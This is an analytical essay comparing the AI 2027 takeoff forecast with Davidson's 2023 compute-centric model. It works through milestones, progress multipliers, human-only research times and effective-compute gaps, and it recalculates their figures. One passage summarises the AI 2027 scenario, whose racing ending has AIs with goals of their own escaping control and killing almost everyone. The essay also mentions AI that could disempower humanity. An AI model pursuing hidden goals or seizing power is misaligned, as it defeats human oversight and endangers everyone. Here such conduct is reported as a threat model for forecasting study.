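# Why AI 2027 predicts a faster takeoff after automation than the 2023 compute-centric model

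## The two forecasts and the terms they share

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a large effect on the world to transforming it completely. Forecasters place the start and end of that period at different points, and their estimates of its length run from months to decades. The length matters because a takeoff of ten years would give governments and companies time to notice and respond, while one of ten months might not.

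In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated that AI would need about three years to go from being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that AI would need about one year to go from automating the coding in AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Superintelligence is beyond the endpoint of Davidson's forecast, so the later forecast appears to have AI going further in a third of the time.

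### Davidson's question

Davidson's report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, came out in June 2023. It builds on "biological anchors", a method his colleague Ajeya Cotra developed for predicting when AI would match people. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, and then projected when somebody could afford that much. The method's central quantity is the training requirement, which is the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) needed to train, with 2020 algorithms, an AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. Davidson's median estimate was 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, about 330 billion times the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of a training run that had already taken place when he wrote.

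Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development. The blogger Scott Alexander, summarising the report for Astral Codex Ten, used the programming assistants of the day as an example. If such an assistant does 1% of the work of building the next AI, the next AI arrives slightly sooner. An AI that can do anything a person can do could do all of the work, and people could run millions of copies of it. Davidson put this loop into an economic simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. He kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements, but the loop and larger assumed budgets for training and running AI moved the median date for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks from 2053 to 2043.

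Davidson mainly wanted to know how many years would pass between the point where AI could "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the point where it could do the same for all of them. The date was a by-product. He counts as a cognitive task any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a human brain does, so a plumber's work includes cognitive tasks even though automating the physical part would take a robot. "Readily" means that firms could profitably reorganize their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that the AI can perform the task and that there are enough chips to run it at the scale required. An AI that translated contracts perfectly could not yet automate contract translation if the world had only enough chips to run it for a single law firm.

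Davidson conceded that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. One or two isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He calculated that 20% corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion and about half of that went to labour. At the other end, he thought AI that could replace all human cognitive output could very likely disempower humanity permanently if that were its goal.

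In an older usage, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, "takeoff" means only the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Davidson deliberately chose an earlier window because he thought the bigger dispute was about how fast AI would go from being hugely important but below human level to reaching human level. His summary spends a few lines on what comes afterwards.

### The AI 2027 forecast

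Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. Both had given Davidson feedback on his report. Their takeoff forecast is a research supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a much more widely read scenario dated 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs automate coding in early 2027 and then take over AI research. The scenario has two endings. In the racing ending, the company presses on despite signs that its AIs have goals of their own; it has superintelligence by December 2027, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and, with some luck, keeps control.

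In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explained that the team wrote the AI 2027 story because many people talked about an AI takeover, but he knew of no good scenario that followed events from start to finish. He said the takeoff forecast, a supplement to the story, came late in the project. It influenced the spacing of the story's milestones, but doubling or halving the takeoff speed would have required a lot of rewriting, and the supplement mostly explained the team's reasoning. The story's dates are therefore not an independent check on the forecast's dates.

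The supplement takes automated coding as given and estimates the time from there to superintelligence. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland judged how long human researchers would need on their own and how much faster the work would go with AI doing the research. They also assumed that training compute does not increase, so all of the progress has to come from software.

### Chips, software and effective compute

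Both forecasts divide AI progress into hardware and software. Hardware supplies physical computation, or "compute". Software progress means better algorithms, data and methods, which get more capability from the same chips. Effective compute is the product of the two:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

Davidson suggested, as an example, that one FLOP of training with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 would then match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2020. He also estimated that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. At that rate, a company that repeated a training run a year later, with the same chips and training time, would do as well as if it had bought twice as many chips.

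Because these quantities grow so much, forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Multiplying quantities means adding their OOMs, so software that is ten times better (one OOM) on a hundred times as much hardware (two OOMs) gives three OOMs of effective compute, a factor of 1,000. Davidson's best guess was that going from automating 20% of tasks to 100% would take four more OOMs, a factor of 10,000.

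This way of counting relies on a strong assumption, which gives the compute-centric model its name. Davidson supposed that some amount of compute, however vast, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later software progress only reduces the amount needed. He listed as a limitation that he had not modelled data or training environments (the exercises in which an AI practises a skill). Kokotajlo and Lifland gave these more attention. They considered that AI might progress from automating coding to automating research through the writing of new exercises, such as one in which an AI manages a team of coding AIs and has to replicate a published paper. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which still uses effective compute in its own model, wrote that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

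Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month at an AI company, one big training run uses most of the chips. Several teams share the rest, which is called experiment compute. Each team does one small training run a week, with still smaller runs in between to catch bugs. An AI that can write the code for an experiment in a minute does not add to experiment compute, and much of the argument over takeoff speed is about how much this limit slows research.

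### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland marked out the road with four milestones.

The superhuman coder (SC) is an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as an AI company's best coder, and 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. A company with 300 researchers would have 9,000 agents, each finishing in a day what takes the best coder a month. People would still decide which experiments are worth running.

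A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) makes that decision too. It does the whole job of the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. For example, it would look at the results of ten small training runs and judge which idea deserves a large one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a plainer test, by which a company has roughly reached this point when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team in the world without any AI.

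The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading company. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured that gap in doublings. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap is two doublings. A SIAR is then four doublings above the best researcher, so its work is worth sixteen times as much as the best researcher's, not counting its speed or the number of copies.

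Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have that kind of lead in all cognitive work, not only AI research. It would surpass the best tax lawyer at tax law and the best epidemiologist at tracing an outbreak, each by twice the gap between the best and the median professional in that field.

AI 2027 starts timing the takeoff in March 2027 because its scenario reaches the superhuman coder in that month. The date is an assumption rather than a prediction. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach general human level, but their medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

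Their dates have since moved later, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's old forecasting model in December 2025 and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the SC, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In their latest published update, of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, which implies automated coding by then. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

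### One year against three

| | AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Compute-centric model |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Superhuman coder, assumed for March 2027 | AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks |
| Clock stops | Artificial superintelligence | AI that could automate 100% of cognitive tasks |
| Median | About 1 year (April 2028) | 2.9 years |
| Middle 80% of outcomes | 3 months to more than 70 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years |

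In AI 2027's race ending, going from a superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) takes nine months, slightly less than the forecast's median. Davidson used his judgment to adjust his simulation's results for factors it left out. He ended with a median of three years and a wider spread, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th.

The medians are the least secure part of either forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that theirs "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and their range starts at a few months and extends into the next century. Davidson described his own probabilities as "still massively in flux". His narrower range is not a sign of better evidence, because his simulated percentiles exclude every run in which full automation does not arrive by 2100, while the slow end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range falls after that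 year.

A more basic problem with comparing one year to three is that the forecasts cover different periods. Davidson's runs from when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work to when it reaches human level, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's starts with AI that is already better than every human coder and ends at superintelligence. Open Philanthropy published Davidson's guess that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year, which is consistent with the AI 2027 figure. So a good part of the headline gap comes from the choice of start and end points. Any real disagreement must be in the calculations of how far AI still has to go and how quickly automated research can get it there.

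## How AI 2027 gets from automated coding to superintelligence in months

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a human-only time and a progress multiplier. The human-only time is how long the company's researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help, new colleagues or extra chips. The multiplier is how many times faster software progress is with AI than without it. If one week with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier gives a rough estimate of how long the step would actually take.

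"Without AI" here means that people choose the experiments and write the code themselves. They may still run experiments on AI models, since AI research consists largely of that, and use models to generate training data.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier on arrival | Human-only time to the next milestone | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | 5 | 15% chance of zero, otherwise 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years |
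| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | | |

An 80% range leaves a 10% chance that the true value is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. The central estimates add up to 118 years of human research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to complete in about a year. Their multipliers rely on small surveys of AI researchers. The human-only times have less support, because the first is a judgment and the other two come from a formula that extends it.

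### Four years to automate the rest of research

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possibilities for what it would take to automate the choice and interpretation of experiments as well as the coding.

AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher takes no time, because the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher or very close to one. People are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. Coding skill might carry over to research, or a great scientist might differ from a great engineer mainly in what they know, which an AI can pick up.

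Kokotajlo and Lifland gave another 25% to the possibility that the AI only needs new training exercises, no more expensive to run than the old ones. It might have to predict an experiment's result before the experiment runs. Or, with training data that ends six months ago, it might have to pick the most promising breakthroughs since then. They guessed that human engineers would need about two years to build and test such exercises, with a range of one to four. The exercises would be hard to grade, because nobody knows the right answer to many research questions. They replied that coding has the same problem, since no answer key can establish whether a program is secure and does what the scientist in charge wanted, and that in this scenario somebody has already solved it for coding.

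AI 2027 gives a 30% chance that the same kind of exercises would need much more compute, for example because whole teams of AIs would have to work through large projects that would take people years. With training compute fixed, the company would have to wait for better algorithms to reduce the amount needed. AI 2027 estimates that this would take human researchers about five years, with a range of two to fifteen.

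The last 30% covers cases where the obstacle is scientific, for example if a researcher has to learn from far less data than a coder does and current methods cannot manage it. Kokotajlo and Lifland again guessed about five years, with the same range. They argued that researchers have overcome similar barriers in years rather than decades, and pointed to progress in game-playing AI after AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. They also noted that the forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. Most obstacles large enough to rule out a superhuman researcher that year would probably have ruled out the coder too.

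For the 85% of cases in which something is missing, they replaced these separate estimates with a single lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, centred on four years. This simplification makes little difference, since mixing the estimates directly gives nearly the same centre and raises the 90th percentile only from ten years to about twelve. Later in the same document, they give the lognormal's 90th percentile as twenty years, which is harder to reconcile with the separate estimates.

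### Nineteen years, then ninety-five

Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated the later steps because it is hard to intuit how long people would take to improve an AI that already does research better than they do. They assumed that each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies the value of the AI's work by the same factor. Davidson's model makes a similar assumption. The size of the factor also determines whether progress with a fixed supply of chips speeds up or slows to a halt.

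AI 2027 defines the SIAR so that the gap between it and the SAR is twice the gap between the SAR and an AI that matches the company's median researcher. Crossing the larger gap should therefore take twice as many doublings of research effort as crossing the smaller one.

To count the doublings, they needed to know how much research had already happened. They assumed that by the time an AI matches the median researcher, the field will have put in ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace. From there to the SAR they allowed five more human-only years: the four years from SC to SAR, plus about one for the stretch between the median-level AI and the SC. The total rises from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. Twice as many doublings means applying that factor twice:

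15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75

33.75 − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 years

The one extra year comes from a loose calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the median-level AI would arrive up to three calendar months before the SC, and converted this into up to three years of human research. At a multiplier of 5, three months is only fifteen months of human research. Their central figure of five years still holds after the correction, but the error shows how rough the inputs are.

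The same formula roughly reproduces the published range of 2.3 to 380 years for the step from SAR to SIAR. AI 2027 lets the five years vary from one to 25, which gives 2.3 to 394 years. It holds the ten years of earlier research fixed "for simplicity". If that figure were 20, the central estimate would fall from 19 years to 14, and if it were five, the estimate would rise to 30.

For the final step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many jumps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR would separate the SIAR from superintelligence. They thought it would take a bit less than one jump to gain the required lead over a whole profession rather than one company's staff, and about half a jump to extend that lead from AI research to all other cognitive work. They settled on 1.5 jumps in total, with a range from 0.3 to 7.5. Each jump multiplies the total research effort by 2.25, so 1.5 jumps multiply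 it by about 3.4, from 33.75 years to 114, a gap of 80 years. Their simulation draws both the size and the number of jumps from wide distributions, and its median gap is somewhat higher, at 95 years.

The half-jump matters because it is the step from an AI that is brilliant at AI research to one that is brilliant at everything. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a sympathetic critique of the forecast, singled out this step as a stack of guesses. In the comments, another reader called it under-argued, and one of the forecast's authors agreed, explaining that "we didn't get around to it". The author then sketched the argument that an AI able to run long research projects in many different situations has skills that should transfer to other work, and that if it also learns from less data than people do, it can quickly pick up the facts of a new field. That is plausible for tax law, where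 the facts are written down, but less obviously true of work where feedback is slow or much of the knowledge is in people's heads.

### Turning human years into months

Dividing four years by a multiplier of 5 gives 0.8 years for the step from SC to SAR. The forecast implies a shorter time, because the AI keeps improving during this step and reaches a multiplier of 25 by the end. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the multiplier rise exponentially from 5 to 25, so it grows by the same percentage for each equal amount of progress and is about 11 halfway to SAR.

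If H is the human-only time, and the multiplier rises in this way from M₁ to M₂, then

calendar time = (H / M₁) × (1 − M₁/M₂) / ln(M₂/M₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first bracket is how long the step would take if the AI never improved. The rest is the saving from improvement along the way, which cuts the time by half or slightly more in each of the three steps.

| Step | H | M₁ to M₂ | H / M₁ | Calendar time by the formula | Published median |
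|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.80 years | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.76 years | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.38 years | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The small mismatch in the first row comes from the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Including it lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to 3.4, and the formula then gives 0.34 years.

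Kokotajlo and Lifland described their rule only in a footnote: "The interpolation is done exponentially." This could mean that the multiplier rises exponentially with progress, as the formula assumes, or with calendar time. If it rose with calendar time, the last two steps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years, well short of the published medians. For the slow end of the first step, the formula gives 0.96 years, close to the 0.95 they reported, which also supports it.

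AI 2027's published range for the step from SAR to SIAR has an upper end of 56 years, which fits neither version. The formula turns 380 human-only years into about six. The range of dates for the SIAR ends in 2034, which is consistent with six years, not 56. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

Each step would take people about five times as long as the one before, but the steps take no more calendar time because the multiplier rises by at least the same factor. The one-year takeoff depends heavily on this rise. If the multiplier reached 25 with the SAR and then stopped rising, the last two steps would take 0.76 and 3.8 years, and the whole takeoff would take about five years.

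### Why harder ideas do not break the calculation

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the same effort yields less progress later on. Any forecast that multiplies today's rate of progress by some AI speed-up has to account for this. The AI 2027 team did so incorrectly in a different model, which forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. That model assumed that an AI that doubled research productivity would permanently double the pace of software progress. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025, it fixed the mistake and lowered its estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated. Together, these changes made the median date for the superhuman coder about two years later.

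In his AXRP interview, Lifland illustrated the error with the extreme case of an AI that speeds up research a million times when algorithms are already almost as good as they can ever be. It would make very little progress because hardly any is left to make, though the same AI would make a great deal in the present. A speed-up measured at one stage of research therefore cannot simply be multiplied by the rate of progress at another.

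He argued that the takeoff forecast avoids this because it is "comparing like to like". The human-only time is how long people would take starting from the same point as the AI, with the same easy ideas used up, so it is longer if the remaining ideas are hard. The multiplier then compares people with AI at that same stage.

This defence is sound, but it depends entirely on the human-only times. The later two explicitly allow for ideas getting harder to find, through the doublings of research effort. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they tried to allow for this only implicitly, through their intuitions about how long the work would take. Lifland said the human-only times were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. Researchers can say how much a shortage of chips slows down an experiment, but they have no experience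 of spending decades improving an AI that is better at their job than they are, without being allowed to use it.

### The spread of outcomes

The simulation's median dates are July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR, and April 2028 for superintelligence. The 80% ranges widen quickly with each milestone. They run from March 2027 to March 2028 for the SAR, from May 2027 to 2034 for the SIAR, and from June 2027 to some time after 2100 for superintelligence.

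The median for the whole takeoff is thirteen months, although the medians for the three steps add up to only nine. Each step could take much longer than its median but only slightly less time, so a slow step lengthens the total by more than a fast one shortens it.

The slowest outcomes come from the extrapolation. If people took 25 years instead of five to get from the median-level AI to the SAR, they would take 394 years to get from there to the SIAR and about 18,000 more to reach superintelligence. Even if AI made progress 250 to 2,000 times faster, that last step would take about 30 calendar years. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the million-year end of their final range was probably too high. They kept it because progress from software alone, with no more training compute, could conceivably become extremely slow before reaching superintelligence.

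The forecast is therefore split, despite its median of about a year. Many runs finish within months, but a substantial minority stall for years or decades. The simulation leaves out growth in computing power, which would matter a great deal in the stalled runs.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch (Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Sergio Abriola and Tolga Bilge) for estimates. Their combined estimate for the step from SC to SAR was 0.55 years, with an upper end of 2.1 years, against 0.3 years in the main forecast. Three of them also estimated that, assuming a SAR in 2027, the step from SAR to SIAR would take one year, more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

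The outside forecasters estimated that the research would take humans alone 11.5 years, against 19 in the main forecast. They expected it to take one year with AI, which implies an average speed-up of about 12, whereas the main forecast implies more than 60. Their forecast was slower because they doubted that AI would speed up the research as much, not because they thought the research was harder. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) gives their reasons. Experiments can take weeks or months to produce a result, and researchers need a lot of context about their organisation and the outside world to make good decisions.

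The company wrote that these developments would come "much later" than AI 2027 predicted, but it disagreed less about the speed of takeoff. Its forecasters estimated about a year and a half from SC to SIAR, compared with seven months in the main forecast, and gave almost no weight to extremely slow outcomes. The upper end of their estimate for the step from SAR to SIAR was only 2.1 years. They were more sceptical than Kokotajlo and Lifland about a takeoff in months, but more confident that the process would not stall.

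### How much depends on the guesses

The formula makes it easy to try other inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Total time from SC to ASI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years |
| Double every human-only time | 1.7 years |
| Halve every multiplier | 1.7 years |
| Do both | 3.4 years |
| Halve only the SAR's multiplier, to 12.5 | 1.2 years |
| Let five years from median-level AI to SAR become ten, leaving the first step alone | 2.3 years |
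| Stop the multiplier from rising above 25 | 5.0 years |

Doubling every human-only time has the same effect as halving every multiplier, because only the ratio between them matters, so errors in the two can cancel. One commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

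The most revealing change is from five years to ten, because the five-year estimate feeds into both later steps. Ten years would give 60 human-only years from SAR to SIAR and 560 from SIAR to superintelligence. An error in this one estimate, which covers a period before full research automation, would make the takeoff more than twice as long. Lowering the estimate to two and a half years would shorten the takeoff by only about four months.

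The critique also argues that confidence in the final date should be well below confidence in any single step, because most of the guesses depend on the one before. Errors can partly cancel when several methods estimate the same quantity, but most of the forecast doesn't combine estimates in this way. Kokotajlo and Lifland also lacked time to make separate estimates, and each chose some of the inputs. They said the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view, to the extent that it represents one person's.

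AI 2027 lists uncertainty about the multipliers among the things it did not model. Every run of the simulation uses a multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), although one of the survey-based estimates behind that number had a 90% range of 5 to 112. With everything else unchanged, a multiplier of 5 gives a total of nearly two years, and a multiplier of 112 gives about six months. The published spread is wide, but it is still too narrow because it comes entirely from variation in the human-only times.

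Another omission is the time it takes to put a better algorithm to use. A company that discovers one may have to train a new model before its AI researchers get any smarter. In the AI 2027 story, this adds little delay because the company mostly continues training its existing AIs instead of starting again. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added the training runs to its newer model, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Halstead, one of its authors, also worried about delays that no simple model includes. In a quarter of his simulated runs, he set a minimum of six months between the automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task.

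The AI Futures Project now forecasts a slower takeoff, but still gives a substantial chance to one as fast as in AI 2027. With Lifland's inputs, its December 2025 model gave a 38% chance of getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence within the old median time. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put his median at about two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than ten. Part of the extra year over the old median arises because he counted from the automated coder, which should arrive somewhat before the superhuman coder.

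## How the compute-centric model gets from 20% to 100% automation in years

Kokotajlo and Lifland divided years of human research by a multiplier. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, divided a distance by a speed:

takeoff time = effective FLOP gap / growth of effective compute in the largest training run

The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20%. If the gap is four OOMs and the largest training run grows by half an OOM a year, takeoff lasts eight years.

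The largest training run grows when software improves, when a dollar buys more FLOP, or when somebody spends more dollars:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of software, FLOP per dollar and spending, so their growth rates add. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a weaker AI that takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train and a stronger one that takes 10<sup>36</sup>, a gap of six OOMs. If software and FLOP per dollar each grow at 40% a year and spending grows at 30%, effective compute grows at 110%. With continuous compounding, it triples every year and grows by six OOMs in about 13 years.

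### Where the four OOMs come from

Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. His median estimate for 100% is 10<sup>36</sup>, which is four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more, though he thought a gap of anywhere from one to eight OOMs was plausible.

Davidson borrowed an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood. In his version, each piece of land is a task, and its area represents what people earned from that task in 2020. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

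The training requirement limits how large the gap can be. When Davidson wrote, the biggest training run had used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so AI was at most 11.5 OOMs away from performing every task. It was clearly not yet performing a fifth of them, so the gap was smaller than that. Davidson doubted that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would be enough to automate a fifth of tasks, which reduces the maximum gap to nine OOMs. Extrapolating the growth of the AI market suggested that even 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would fall short, which reduces it to about 7.5.

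These limits are only as reliable as the figure of 10<sup>36</sup>, which comes from comparisons with biology. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this approach to Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AI would match people in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

Within the limits, Davidson drew on several kinds of evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
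|---|---|---|
| How much training different tasks need | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 | 4 |
| How quickly AI improves at one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Brain size across animal species | About 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller, by an unknown amount | 4 |

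The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated how language models' test scores would rise with more training, and projected that models would master the easiest test four or five OOMs of compute before the hardest. Davidson started with four OOMs and subtracted one because newer training methods get more out of each FLOP. He guessed at two more to add because real jobs vary more than language tests do, which brought the total to five. He also noted that AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, took about four OOMs more compute to train than GPT-1, a language model of similar size. If some jobs need AI trained like AlphaStar, the gap could be much wider.

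**One kind of task.** GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor GPT-2, or two and a half OOMs more. Davidson's "extremely rough sense" was that once AI could do a fifth of language work, two more improvements of that size would let it do the rest. He was relying on his impression of how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, and he worried that people are bad at comparing systems much less intelligent than themselves. The board game Go offers a more objective measure, though it is only one game. AlphaGo needed between four and nine doublings of training compute, or one to three OOMs, to go from an intermediate amateur's level to the world champion's.

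Studies of brain volume suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases make a brain ten times as large and add about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. Davidson thought this would raise the share of cognitive tasks a worker could do from less than a fifth to nearly all. A model ten times as large usually needs about 100 times as much training compute, so the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation would be two OOMs. But people with bigger brains don't get more years to learn. If AI training scaled the same way, the gap would be only one OOM.

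This extrapolates a weak statistical relationship far beyond any brain that has existed. It also assumes that AI's abilities rise together, as people's roughly do. Davidson's own counterexample was a calculator, which can multiply seven-digit numbers but do nothing else, while someone with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply them in their head.

Comparisons between species give even rougher estimates. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees', which suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude. A comparison with rats suggests four to six, assuming that rats bred for the purpose could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, an idea Davidson called "not crazy".

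**Horizon length**, a term from Cotra's report, is roughly how long an AI has to work before it gets useful feedback. Predicting the next word provides feedback at once, while managing a construction project might not provide any for months. If training compute rises in proportion to horizon length, going from ten-second tasks to month-long ones adds about five orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this little weight because he thought the concept's usefulness was debatable and did not know whether AI at the 20% mark would need a very different horizon length from AI that can perform every task.

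Partly automating a job can be of little use. For example, an AI that can turn an outline into a presentation doesn't help much if somebody has to spend an hour formatting the outline first. Firms might therefore automate little of a job until AI can do nearly all of it. Many jobs also share component tasks, so they could become automatable at about the same time. Both effects would narrow the gap. This is a good argument with a high weight, but it doesn't establish whether the gap shrinks by half an OOM or by three.

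A weighted average of this evidence helped Davidson settle on four OOMs. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that most of the figures are lower bounds, which should not be averaged. If brain sizes show that the gap is at least one OOM and language tests show that it is at least four, then it is at least four, even though the average is two and a half. The reviewer also thought that progress within one domain was the wrong thing to measure, because the gap is meant to capture differences between domains. For example, AI had already passed the best people at Go but could not do other kinds of work at all.

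The objection about averaging seems right, and it suggests a wider gap and a slower takeoff. The difficulty of partly automating jobs suggests a narrower gap and a faster takeoff. Four OOMs is a reasonable compromise, but the evidence would support three or six almost as well. Davidson would have guessed two or three if full automation took only 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train, and five or six if it took 10<sup>38</sup> or more.

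### One step of the simulation

The speed is harder to calculate than the distance because AI raises it along the way. Davidson therefore needed the Full Takeoff Model, which the research group Epoch AI coded and ran, as described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The simulation moves forward in small steps of time, and each step goes like this:

1. The program multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
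2. It converts this into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, and checks that there are enough chips to run AI on all of those tasks.
3. With that share automated, it calculates how much software research, hardware research and ordinary production the world gets done.
4. Software research raises software efficiency, hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, and production raises GDP, which pays for bigger training runs. The new values go into the next step.

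The compute-centric model needs a training requirement for every level of automation, not just for 20% and 100%. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about his draft, Davidson explained that he interpolated between those two points. With his best-guess inputs, AI can perform half of all tasks after a training run of about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP. Going from 20% to 50% automation therefore takes 1.7 orders of magnitude more training compute, and going from 50% to 100% takes another 2.3.

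He called his way of extending this to other levels "pretty hacky". It makes the compute requirement for easy tasks fall when the requirement for the hardest tasks rises, though there is no reason it should. For example, if the hardest tasks turn out to need 10<sup>39</sup> FLOP and the requirement for 20% stays at 10<sup>32</sup>, the formula stretches the whole curve, and the requirement for automating 5% of tasks falls to about a twelfth of what it was.

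The second operation's check for enough chips to run the AI rarely matters. By the time anyone can afford a training run of 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, the same chips could run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI. Measuring takeoff from when AI can *perform* the tasks, instead of when it could *automate* them, changes its length by less than a year.

The third operation uses three equations, one for each kind of output. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each combines capital, human labour and effective compute at the current level of automation. Each is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which treats the work as a collection of tasks. Doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing too little of another. When AI takes over some tasks, people move to the rest and total output rises. The remaining human tasks still limit output,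 so a billion AI programmers would not make research a billion times faster.

Davidson also assumed that neither people nor AI can do a fixed share of each kind of work. In hardware research and ordinary production, machines and buildings supply this share. In software research, compute for experiments supplies it, so a shortage of chips can slow progress even after AI has automated all the thinking.

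Better software speeds up further research in two ways. It makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can do more tasks, and it lets the same chips run more AIs on the tasks already automated. Better hardware does the same after a delay, since factories have to make the new chips first.

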